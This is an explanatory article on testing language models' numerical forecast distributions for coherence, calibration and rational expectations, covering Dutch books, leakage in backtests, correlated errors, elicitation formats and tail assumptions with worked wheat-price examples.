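# Testing whether a language model's forecast distributions are coherent beyond the mean

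## Forecast distributions, coherence and rational expectations

A forecast distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster states for the possible values of an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation rate or tomorrow's highest temperature. A point forecast gives only a single number, while a distribution also shows how far off that number might be and in which direction. Central banks and weather forecasters have issued such distributions for decades. Large language models now produce them on request, and people use them to make decisions. A model's point forecasts can be good even when its stated uncertainty is badly wrong. Most tests for this problem come from economics and statistics, where researchers built them to judge the stated beliefs of households, firms and meteorologists.

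### Same mean, different forecasts

Suppose Ines and Tom each forecast the price of a tonne of wheat after the next harvest. Both give a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean, or probability-weighted average, of 100 euros, but Ines's standard deviation is 5 euros and Tom's is 20. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It equals the square of the standard deviation, so it is 25 for Ines and 400 for Tom.

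Quantiles make the difference easier to see. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the p10 and a 90% chance of falling below the p90. Ines's p10 and p90 are about 94 and 106 euros, and Tom's are about 74 and 126. The forecasts differ far more in the tails, the parts of a distribution beyond an extreme quantile such as p5 or p95. Tom gives a price above 120 euros a chance of about 16%, while Ines gives it about 3 in 100,000. A bakery deciding whether to lock in a price today would act very differently on the two forecasts, but someone who scored only the means would rate them equally, whatever the price turned out to be.

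Two forecasts with the same mean and variance can still differ. Suppose Rosa assigns a 90% probability to a price of 93.33 euros and a 10% probability to a drought price of 160. Her mean is 100 and her standard deviation is 20, exactly like Tom's, but her distribution is lopsided. Its skew, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, is about 2.7, while Tom's is zero.

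Some builders of forecasting systems already choose not to use the spread a model states. *LEAP* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's central estimate for a continuous quantity but takes the uncertainty from a fixed table, according to the kind of evidence. This is a sensible precaution if stated spreads are poor. Judging whether they are poor requires a standard for a good spread, and three different standards are in use.

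### Coherence

Stated probabilities are coherent if they agree with each other under the rules of probability, whatever the outcome. The term comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1930s treated a degree of belief as the price at which a person would take either side of a bet. If the prices violate the probability axioms, an opponent can always choose a set of bets that makes money in every possible case, called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives this theorem and its converse, that prices satisfying the axioms never permit a Dutch book, given suitable limits on the bets.

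*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a real model. For a stock's return on one day, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to a return anywhere in the two ranges combined. The first two add up to only 0.7833. An opponent who buys the bets on the separate ranges and sells the bet on the combined range gains 0.0334 per unit whatever the stock does, because the payouts cancel.

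Philosophers have long argued about whether Dutch book arguments prove that incoherent beliefs are irrational. Someone with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, and would be guaranteed to win if a bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet. This dispute matters little for testing, because a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated numbers, and that is a defect in the numbers whether or not anyone bets on them. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match anything one would call its beliefs.

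Coherence is also a weak demand. Any rising list of quantiles fits some distribution, so a single forecast distribution is unlikely to be incoherent. Incoherence is more likely when several answers overlap, as the three stock probabilities do. A coherent forecast can still be very wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

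### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often outcomes occur, so checking it requires outcome data. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* uses weather forecasts as its running example. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and about three quarters of the forecaster's 75% intervals for the maximum temperature in Denver contain the actual maximum.

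*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news. The intervals were too narrow. Even those from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value only 79.1% of the time. But a narrow interval doesn't break any rule of probability, so this result is not evidence about whether the models are coherent.

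### Rational expectations

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, set a stricter standard by proposing that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Muth was describing firms taken together and did not claim that their predictions are perfect or identical. The proposal covers the whole subjective probability distribution, which should agree with the "objective" distribution for the same information, although economists mostly remember it as a claim about average forecasts.

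Later work applies the idea to individuals. In *Examining Income Expectations in the College and Early Post-College Periods*, Crossley, Gong and colleagues (2021) define a person's expectations as rational if the distribution they state for their future income equals the actual distribution of that income, given what they know. Because the definition depends on what the person knows, someone who knows little can have rational expectations and still be inaccurate. Crossley and colleagues note that people with rational but inaccurate beliefs need more information, while people with irrational beliefs need help using the information they have. Presumably the remedies also differ in this way for a language model that has outdated news and one that misreads current news.

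Nobody observes the true distribution, because each harvest yields only one price. Dawid doubted that a "true" probability of rain on a given day was meaningful, and considered it an advantage of calibration that it doesn't require one. A test of rational expectations therefore has to check consequences of the hypothesis, for example that forecast errors average zero or that they are as large as the stated variance implies.

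### How the demands come apart

A forecaster with rational expectations is coherent, because true probabilities obey the rules of probability. It is also calibrated in the long run. However, there are several ways a forecaster can be coherent and calibrated without having rational expectations.

Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, gave the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person's forecasts are coherent, since no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against them, but they are not calibrated and will prove wrong within days.

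A forecaster can just as easily be calibrated with little information. One who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, as Dawid observes, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated a numerical example. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and states the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every time. For each outcome they recorded the probability that each forecaster had assigned to values at or below it. These probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 if a forecaster is calibrated, and they did so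 for both forecasters.

Another forecaster, which Gneiting and colleagues credit to the meteorologist Hamill, picks at random in each round among three wrong distributions. One has a mean half a unit too high, another has a mean half a unit too low, and the third has the right mean but too high a variance, 1.69. The errors nearly cancel, so the histogram looks flat, and the departure from perfect calibration never exceeds 0.0032. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that evaluators should look for the sharpest (most concentrated) distributions among those that are calibrated. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness in a single number.

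The climatological forecaster has rational expectations if it could not observe μ, because its stated distribution is then exactly right given its information. If it could observe μ but ignored it, its forecasts are still calibrated and coherent, but they are not rational in Muth's sense. A tester who doesn't know what information a model had can't tell these cases apart from the forecasts alone.

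### What Dawid proved

Dawid considered a forecaster who states a probability each day and learns the outcome before stating the next. He proved that if the forecaster is coherent, they must assign a probability of one to being calibrated in the long run. This result concerns the forecaster's own beliefs, so it does not guarantee that the forecasts will actually be calibrated.

Each day's forecast error is 1 minus the stated probability of rain if it rains, and 0 minus that probability if it doesn't. Under the forecaster's own distribution, this error has an expected value of zero given everything known the day before. The errors therefore have no predictable drift (their running sum, suitably weighted, is a martingale), and their average converges to zero with probability one. The same holds for any infinite selection of days, such as all days with a 30% forecast or all days after a wet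 one, as long as the rule for choosing a day uses only information available beforehand. The result also covers 75% intervals and the stated means of any quantity with bounded variance.

This probability is the forecaster's own, so the forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong about the weather. Oakes (1985), in a reply, showed that for any coherent forecaster one can write down a law for the weather that makes the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, rain could follow 80% of the time when the forecast is 30%, 20% of the time when the forecast is 80%, and so on across the scale, so that no forecast matches its frequency.

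Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster states a median temperature every evening, and 80 of the next 100 days turn out warmer than the median. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each day was an independent coin flip, so the chance of 80 or more warmer days is less than one in a billion. The forecaster would naturally want to shift the medians upward, but each median already took the earlier misses into account, so a further correction means abandoning the distribution, which is incoherent. Dawid recommended abandoning it anyway, and admitted to losing confidence that the theory of coherence applies everywhere. Kadane was less troubled, because a complete distribution already specifies how its owner would respond to every possible record, and no finite run of days contradicts a claim about the infinite future. Kadane saw a practical difficulty instead, which is that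 no person could write such a distribution down.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent assessor who knows all the previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, while one without feedback expects it only under further conditions. Tests of language models usually give no feedback. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session, so it doesn't see earlier outcomes. Without feedback, a forecaster might state median inflation for 50 countries in one sitting, just before an oil shock pushes inflation above the stated median in 40 of them. The forecaster may still have been coherent, and may even have given such a shock a decent probability, because the 50 errors were not independent.

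A model can fail a test of rational expectations and still be coherent. Its forecasts may be consistent with each other but wrong, or a common shock may have hit the sample. Incoherence does rule out rational expectations, however, because answers that contradict each other can't all equal the true probabilities.

### Two laws for means and variances

Much of the testing rests on two identities. Write $Y$ for the outcome and $I$ for some news that will arrive before it. The law of iterated expectations is

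$$E[Y] = E\big[E[Y \mid I]\big],$$

which means that today's mean equals the average of the means that will hold after the news, weighted by the chance of each piece of news. The law of total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid I)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid I]\big).$$

Today's variance is the average variance that will remain after the news, plus the variance of the means themselves.

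In the wheat example, suppose the government publishes a crop report tomorrow. The report will move the mean price to either 90 or 110 euros, with equal probability, and the remaining variance will be 100 in either case. Today's mean must then be 100 euros. Today's variance must be 200, which is the remaining 100 plus another 100 because each possible mean lies 10 euros from today's. The standard deviation is therefore about 14 euros.

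A forecaster who states a mean of 100 and a variance of 100 today has included the uncertainty that will remain after the report but left out the uncertainty about which report will come. The mean is correct, so a test on means would not detect the error. If the forecaster uses a normal distribution with that variance, and the price is normally distributed after either report, the stated 90% interval will contain the price only about 74% of the time. Gneiting and colleagues' climatological forecaster includes both parts, adding a variance of 1 for μ to 1 for the remaining noise to get 2.

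Testers can check these laws as requirements of coherence before the harvest by eliciting a model's current distribution, its probability for each possible report and its distribution after each report. They can also check the laws against actual reports and prices, in which case the laws are implications of rational expectations.

### Why most tests stopped at the mean

Muth stated the hypothesis for distributions but then worked with a special case in which the random disturbances were normal, the equations were linear, and certainty equivalents existed. In that case, a firm can decide how much to produce as if the mean were certain to occur, so only the mean of its forecast matters. Variance matters in Muth's treatment of inventories, because the amount a speculator holds depends on the variance of the price forecast, but Muth assumed that this variance did not change with the expected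 price.

The remaining claim was easy to test. If expectations are rational, the actual price equals the expected price plus an error that averages zero, so a regression of outcomes on mean forecasts should have a slope of one. The reverse regression, of forecasts on outcomes, has a slope below one even under full rationality, because outcomes vary more than forecasts do. Muth used this to explain why surveys had seemed to show that firms underestimate changes. In the wheat example, the means after the report have a variance of 100 and the prices a variance of 200, so the slope of the reverse regression would be one half.

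The available data also favored tests of the mean. Surveys traditionally asked people for a single expected value, which researchers treated as a mean, though Crossley and colleagues warn that respondents might have been giving a median or a mode. That value was enough for a regression on means. The tests by Crossley and colleagues also use the stated variance, so they only became possible once surveys asked for probabilities.

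Qin and Andriushchenko observe that existing forecasting benchmarks for language models mostly use yes/no or multiple-choice questions from prediction markets, which supply questions with clear resolutions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) is typical. It uses 150 questions and judges models on accuracy, the squared error of the stated probability, and calibration. Newer work such as *OpenEstimate* (2025) scores a model's whole distribution over a numerical quantity.

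The yes/no format has advantages, but the faults at issue cannot occur in it. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the stated probability $p$ is also the mean, and it determines both the variance, $p(1-p)$, and the skew. For example, a forecast of 30% has a variance of 0.21. A model can get the mean right and the spread wrong, as the wheat forecaster did, only when it forecasts a quantity with more than two possible values.

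## Choosing the questions and the outcomes

Questions with numerical answers are easy to write, but it is harder to find enough outcomes that the model has not already seen and that don't all depend on the same few events.

### Leakage

Researchers often backtest a model by asking it to forecast, as of some past date, events that have since resolved. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, which is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the forecast. For example, a model that read last year's wheat price in its training text can state that price with a tiny standard deviation. Its forecast is accurate and its certainty is justified, but the tester learns nothing about how it handles a price it doesn't know.

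Partial recall can distort a variance test more, because it shrinks the errors without necessarily shrinking the stated spread. Suppose a model's errors would have a standard deviation of 14 euros without recall, but the model is overconfident and states 7. If partial recall moves each stated mean halfway to the outcome, the standard deviation of the errors also falls to 7, and the overconfident model passes. With the same recall, a model that correctly stated 14 would look far too cautious.

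Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, do the same arithmetic for yes/no questions. A forecast that moves halfway to the outcome gains 75% of the benefit of full memorisation, because the score squares the remaining error. To test for this kind of effect, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on documents that matched except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. That copy's advantage in squared error grew from roughly zero to 0.063 as the number of documents per question rose to 64, and it was largest on the hardest questions.

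Leakage doesn't affect all models equally. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 models yes/no questions from a prediction market. The accuracy gap between large cloud models and small local ones was 35.8% but fell to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, which suggests that leakage helped the large models more. The ranking of individual models also shifted somewhat. A tester therefore can't apply the same correction to every model's results.

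Even if a model hasn't memorised the answers, the choice of questions can give them away, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. If the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" can be graded in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this kind of reason. Similarly, if a tester asks how many months an event will take and keeps only the events that have already happened, the long waits are missing, so a forecaster with a correct upper tail appears to overestimate the chance of a long wait.

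Search tools can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. Official training cutoffs are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November 2023 when its instructions gave a later cutoff, though Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it may have guessed the date. They treat the model's release date, or the stated cutoff plus a few months, as the safe limit.

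A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't isolate leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about periods close to their cutoff, and backtest scores alone can't separate that knowledge from leakage, however many there are. Separating them requires outside information, such as a sudden jump exactly at a known cutoff or a similar model with a different cutoff. Zhang and Stadie used these methods and found one apparent case of leakage, in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found nothing significant in their other tests, but those tests could have missed smaller effects.

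Leakage can also be small. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied Chronos, a family of models that forecast numerical series, on daily records from American rain gauges. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that the advantage from training on a gauge's own record was less than about 5% of the model's loss. They estimate that each day of these records appeared only about once in Chronos's training. Leakage can be greater for famous numbers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which language models often reproduced past economic values essentially verbatim. If a tester has to use old outcomes, an obscure quantity is therefore probably safer than headline inflation.

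### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to "use only information available before January 2023" doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its forecasts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 yes/no questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between questions the models could have seen resolved and questions they couldn't. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, so difficulty doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage, because models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events.

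Prompting a model to pretend that its knowledge ends earlier works much better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on three kinds of forgetting and found a success rate of about 82.5% for direct facts, such as who was president, but only 19.2% when a later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but the models tended to answer 2021. Forecasting questions mostly resemble the Olympics example. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) got better results by having the model first restate the pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success from 50.5% to 66.4% on a stricter measure of the indirect questions.

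There is less evidence on numerical forecasts, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models three economic statistics and told them to ignore everything after May 2002. One version of the prompt dated the statistics to 2005 and another to 2030. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same spread of answers either way, but none of the three models did so across the dates tested. Changing the date mattered much less when Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff close to the models' release, so that there was little to ignore. This makes it less likely that the models were reacting to the year 2030 for some reason other than failing to ignore later information.

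*Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) asked language models for inflation forecasts and economic risks as of June 2019, and reports that up to 95.6% of a model's responses used terms related to COVID-19. That figure overstates how often the model drew on later knowledge, because the terms include phrases such as "supply chain", and the same model used terms from that list in 79.6% of its forecasts dated a year earlier. Only 0.4% of its answers mentioned COVID-19 or a pandemic explicitly, or 11.6% if the reasoning text is included. Even a few such answers matter when testing the tails, because a model that uses knowledge of the 2020 pandemic will seem to be very good at forecasting rare events.

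### Where questions can come from

Live questions are the surest way to keep a model from already knowing the outcome of a real event, because nobody knows it when the model answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate sixteen American economic indicators every hour until the official release. When they let a model continue for five days afterwards, its estimates jumped to the published value. Live questions accumulate outcomes slowly. Six months of mostly monthly indicators yields fewer than 100 outcomes, however many hourly estimates the models produce.

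Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, such as Metaculus and Polymarket, supply many live questions, but mostly on topics that interest their users. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency and sport. A model with a search tool can also look up the crowd's forecast and copy it, in which case the test measures the spread of the crowd's forecast instead of the model's own.

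Qin and Andriushchenko generated their questions from news articles, which takes less work and prevents memorisation if the articles postdate the model. But this method biases the selection of questions, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One generated question quoted by Paleka and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked in advance. Reporters also probably favour surprising figures, and a sample of these makes a reasonable forecast distribution look too narrow. Other extreme outcomes are missing from the sample. If a company shuts down early in the year, for example, few articles will prompt a question about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero.

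Automatic grading introduces mistakes, at a rate of 1–5% in earlier work that Paleka and colleagues cite. On a yes/no question, a grading mistake can change the squared error by at most 1. On a numerical question, a grader who confuses millions with billions can create an error that outweighs the other 999 questions in a 1,000-question variance test.

Testers can also compute the answers themselves from a dataset, as OpenEstimate does. For example, they might ask for the average blood pressure of smokers over 60 in a health survey. They don't have to wait for the answer, and the model can't have memorised it if nobody has published it. But these questions are about settled facts, so they test uncertainty about the world more than forecasting. The average for a small subgroup is also noisy, and a good distribution has to allow for that noise.

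The tester can simulate an economy or an epidemic, describe its current state to the language model and ask what will happen next. ForecastBench-Sim is a benchmark of this type. The outcomes can't be in any training text, and the tester can rerun the simulation thousands of times from the same state to obtain the true distribution, which is impossible for a real event such as a harvest. However, simulations are less realistic. The designer's choices determine the tails, and a language model may fail because it misinterpreted the simulation's rules.

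Synthetic series are simpler still. Suppose each value equals 0.8 times the previous one plus normal noise with a variance of 1, and the latest value is 5. The next value then has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and the one after it has a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 1.64. A tester who gives the model this equation can test rational expectations directly by comparing the model's stated distribution with the exact answer. If the model is given only past values, it must also estimate the 0.8, and a rational forecast will be somewhat wider. The test requires no knowledge of politics or wheat, so it can reveal a fault in how the model handles uncertainty, but passing it doesn't show that the model's real forecasts are sound.

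### Common shocks

Forecast errors are often related, like those of the 50 inflation forecasts in the earlier oil shock example. A set of forecasts like these may contain little more information than a handful of independent ones. Paleka and colleagues cite questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on the 2024 presidential election. A model that assumed one winner would have had a good chance of topping the benchmark through overconfidence.

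The loss of information is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the questions fall into clusters of $m$, errors in different clusters are independent, and any two errors in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average error in a cluster has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

With independent errors the bracket would equal 1. A total of $n$ questions therefore tells a tester as much about the average error as

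$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 200 questions in 10 clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 4.8 and the effective sample size is about 42.

Treating correlated questions as independent can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the standardised errors (errors divided by the stated standard deviations) average 0.2 and have a standard deviation of 1. If the tester treats all 200 questions as independent, the standard error is 0.07 and the bias looks highly significant. If correlation reduces the effective number of questions to 42, the standard error is 0.15 and the bias could easily be due to chance.

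The correlation to use depends on what the test averages. A variance test averages squared errors. If the errors are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, their squares have correlation $\rho^2$, or 0.04 here, which gives an effective sample size of about 114. But a financial crisis can make all the errors large without pushing them in the same direction, and the squares are then strongly correlated even if the errors are not.

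Asking more questions about the same ten dates barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.2, or 50. Spreading the original 200 questions over 100 dates, with two on each, raises it to about 167. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecast dates have to vary as well as the outcome dates, because otherwise the same election still affects all the questions.

Clustered standard errors account for the remaining correlation by treating each cluster as the unit of evidence. Zhang and Stadie resample whole groups of questions that share a source and a month. The choice of cluster affects the width of the intervals. Yang and colleagues got wider ones when they resampled neighbouring rain gauges together, because the same storms pass over them. With only ten clusters, the standard errors are often too small. Clustering can't help if one pandemic affects the entire sample, but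 a simulated world can, because the tester can rerun it with a different shock each time.

### Units and scales

If a set of questions mixes unemployment rates with company revenues, raw errors in dollars will outweigh errors in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues divide the surprise in each indicator by the typical size of past surprises. Qin and Andriushchenko divide the width of each interval by the size of the outcome, which works for revenues but fails for quantities near zero, such as monthly inflation. Standardised errors have no units, so they avoid the problem of mixed scales. Testers must also define the outcome in advance, including whether inflation is monthly or yearly and whether the first published figure or a later revision counts.

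Logarithms suit positive quantities that people judge by ratios, such as revenues, populations or death tolls. They don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as profits and growth rates. Suppose a model forecasts a firm's revenue with a p10 of 5 million dollars, a median of 10 million and a p90 of 20 million. On a log scale this forecast is symmetric and fits a normal distribution. In dollars the same distribution has a mean of 11.6 million and a skew of about 1.9. The mean, variance and skew depend on the scale, but whether an interval contains the outcome does not. Testers should choose the scale before they see the results, because a choice made afterwards may determine what the test finds.

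### Markets as an early comparison

While waiting for an outcome, a tester can sometimes compare a model's distribution with one implied by market prices. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) builds such distributions from prices on Kalshi, an exchange where a contract might pay one dollar if monthly inflation exceeds a threshold. Suppose contracts for inflation above 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% cost 70, 35 and 10 cents. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives a 35% chance of inflation between 0.2% and 0.3% and a 25% chance of inflation between 0.3% and 0.4%. That leaves a 10% chance of inflation above 0.4% and a 30% chance of inflation at or below 0.2%.

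These distributions are informative in both their means and their shape. For headline inflation, the typical error of Angelini's market-implied means was 0.169 percentage points, against 0.274 for a six-month moving average. After an unexpectedly high inflation figure, the market's probability of high inflation next time rose while its mean stayed close to the professional consensus, so a comparison of means alone would have missed the change.

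The comparison is most useful when trading is active, the thresholds are close together, and the market and the model forecast the same figure at the same moment. The model also mustn't have access to the prices. Even then, a price reflects fees, thin trading and traders' attitudes to risk as well as probability, and people who buy protection against inflation may push up the price of the upper tail. The prices also don't show how probability is spread beyond the last threshold, so Angelini has to assume a value for each open-ended range, which affects the mean and the standard deviation.

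If a model's stated variance is half the market's, the gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the model is wrong. The model's forecast may reflect better information, or the market's variance may include a risk premium. Agreement would not show that the model is right, since both variances could omit the same risk.

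## Asking the model for a distribution

A language model returns a few numbers that testers must turn into a distribution, much as Angelini had to infer the market's inflation forecast from a few contract prices. The numbers can change with the format of the question, and the variance and skew depend partly on what the tester assumes about values missing from the model's answer.

### Six formats

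In the percentile format, the prompt gives probabilities and the model supplies values. A prompt about wheat might read, "Give the price that wheat has a 10% chance of falling below, then do the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%." This format is useful when the tester doesn't know what range is plausible. However, when asked about an average, the model may give the spread of individual values instead of the uncertainty in the average. For example, the weights of individual American adults with diabetes vary by tens of kilograms, but their average weight is uncertain by far less. The prompts in *OpenEstimate* include warnings about this mistake and about confusing dollars with millions of dollars.

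A model's quantiles may also not fit the distribution named in its answer. One example forecast that *OpenEstimate* shows to models is labelled "Normal" and has a p5, p25, p50, p75 and p95 of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees. But a normal distribution with that p25 and p75 has a p5 of about 21.1 and a p95 of about 30.9, so the tester has to choose which of the five quantiles to match.

In the probability format, the prompt gives the values and the model supplies the probabilities: "What is the probability that the price will be below 80 euros? Between 80 and 90?" *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a version that asks about one event at a time and requires a single decimal number between 0 and 1. Repeating the question with different thresholds gives more points on the distribution. But answers from separate sessions can contradict each other, as the three stock probabilities did for Andrews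 and Sarkar.

Asking for every range in one reply makes contradictions less likely but causes other problems. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asks models for whole percentages that add up to 100, and rescales the answers that don't. A model that follows this rule can't give a rare event a probability of 0.3%. Long lists are also unreliable in the tail. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. A single answer from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave a nonzero probability to only 15 to 19 airports, depending on the departure city. Across 20 identical requests, 32 to 43 airports received a nonzero probability at least once. The most probable destinations settled quickly, so most of the remaining variation was in the tail.

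A tester who wants less detail can ask for one interval, as in "Give a range that you are 90% sure will contain the price." Qin and Andriushchenko used this format and also examined how naming a confidence level affects the answers. One interval is enough to test coverage, but it is a weak basis for other tests. If the model answers 80 to 120 euros, the variance is about 148 under a normal distribution, but about 217 under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The skew is zero under the first assumption and undefined under the second, so neither can show whether drought risk skews the model's forecast.

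The fourth format asks for a named family of distributions and its parameters: "Choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution for the price, and give its parameters." (A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is normal, and a beta distribution covers proportions between 0 and 1.) The answer is a complete distribution, so the tester has no gaps to fill. But a model can easily put a parameter on the wrong scale. The first parameter of a lognormal is the logarithm of the median, so a model that writes 30 when it means 30 dollars states a median of about 10 trillion dollars. *OpenEstimate*'s prompt describes this error and tells the model to check for it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, still made such large mistakes with units that the researchers dropped it from their main analysis.

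*LEAP* deals with such errors by discarding any estimate more than four standard deviations from a reference distribution, if that distribution comes from data. This is reasonable for a forecasting system, but in a test of tails it could remove the forecasts the tester wants to study.

In another version, the model gives a distribution family, a mean and a standard deviation. *OpenEstimate*'s prompt for this version describes the mean as the "most likely value", which is correct for a normal distribution but wrong for a skewed one. In the prompt's own lognormal example, small businesses have an average revenue of 250,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 150,000, but the most likely value is only about 158,000. A model that takes this wording literally would state a mean that is much too low, and the error would look like poor forecasting in a test on means.

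In repeated sampling, the tester asks the model for one possible outcome many times, using the same prompt, such as "Name one price that wheat might have after the next harvest, drawn at random from your forecast." The answers form a histogram. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses a version without instructions, in which the prompt is a bare list of past values and the model continues the list. The forecast distribution consists of ten continuations per series, which are too few to estimate the p5 or p95 well.

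Sampling settings also affect the spread of the answers. That experiment used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely outputs more likely, and a cutoff that kept only the most likely options making up 90% of the probability at each step. If the model generated the entire number in one step and its distribution were normal, the temperature would cut the variance by a fifth, and the two settings together would cut it roughly in half. Real numbers usually take several steps, so the actual effect will differ, but such settings may cause some of the overconfidence a tester finds.

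In the last format, the tester reads token probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Hu and colleagues list the answer options and end the prompt where the letter of an option should come next, so that the probabilities of the letters form a distribution. This works for a few options but is awkward for prices, because a number such as 104.50 takes several tokens and the tester would have to follow every possible sequence. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes how to avoid this by training a predictor to estimate quantiles from the model's internal representations. The predictor is trained on the model's own samples, so it recovers the distribution the model would sample from, which may differ from the one the model would state.

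### From five quantiles to a variance

Suppose a model forecasts the price of wheat with a p10 of 80 euros, a p25 of 89, a median of 100, a p75 of 115 and a p90 of 145. To calculate a mean, variance and skew, the tester needs to know how the probability is spread between these quantiles, below the p10 and above the p90.

The simplest assumption is that the probability between neighboring quantiles is spread evenly. For example, the 15% chance of a price between 80 and 89 euros is then spread equally over every price in that range. The four inner ranges together hold 80% of the probability. The quantiles don't specify how the other 20% is spread, except that half of it lies below 80 euros and half above 145.

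One option is to continue the neighbouring range at the same density until the 10% runs out. The range from 115 to 145 euros holds 15% in 30 euros, so the top 10% takes up another 20 euros and the distribution ends at 165. At the other end it stops at 74. A second option is an exponential tail, which starts at the same density but thins out gradually and never ends. Prices above 145 euros then exceed it by 20 euros on average, and prices below 80 fall short of it by 6 euros on average. (The exponential tail strictly allows negative prices, but their probability is negligible.)

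The mean $\mu$ is the average of the six ranges' means, weighted by their probabilities. The variance follows from the law of total variance. If range $i$ has probability $w_i$, mean $m_i$ and internal variance $v_i$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\sum_i w_i\big[v_i+(m_i-\mu)^2\big].$$

For example, with flat tails the overall mean is 105.9 euros. The top range has a mean of 155 and an internal variance of 33, so it contributes 0.1 × (33 + 49.1²), or about 245, to the overall variance. The skew comes from the same kind of sum with cubed deviations. The results are as follows.

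| Tail assumption | Mean | Variance | Skew | p99 | Chance of a price above 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, ending at 74 and 165 | 105.9 | 537 | 0.87 | 163 | 0% |
| Exponential | 106.6 | 703 | 1.35 | 191 | 3.7% |

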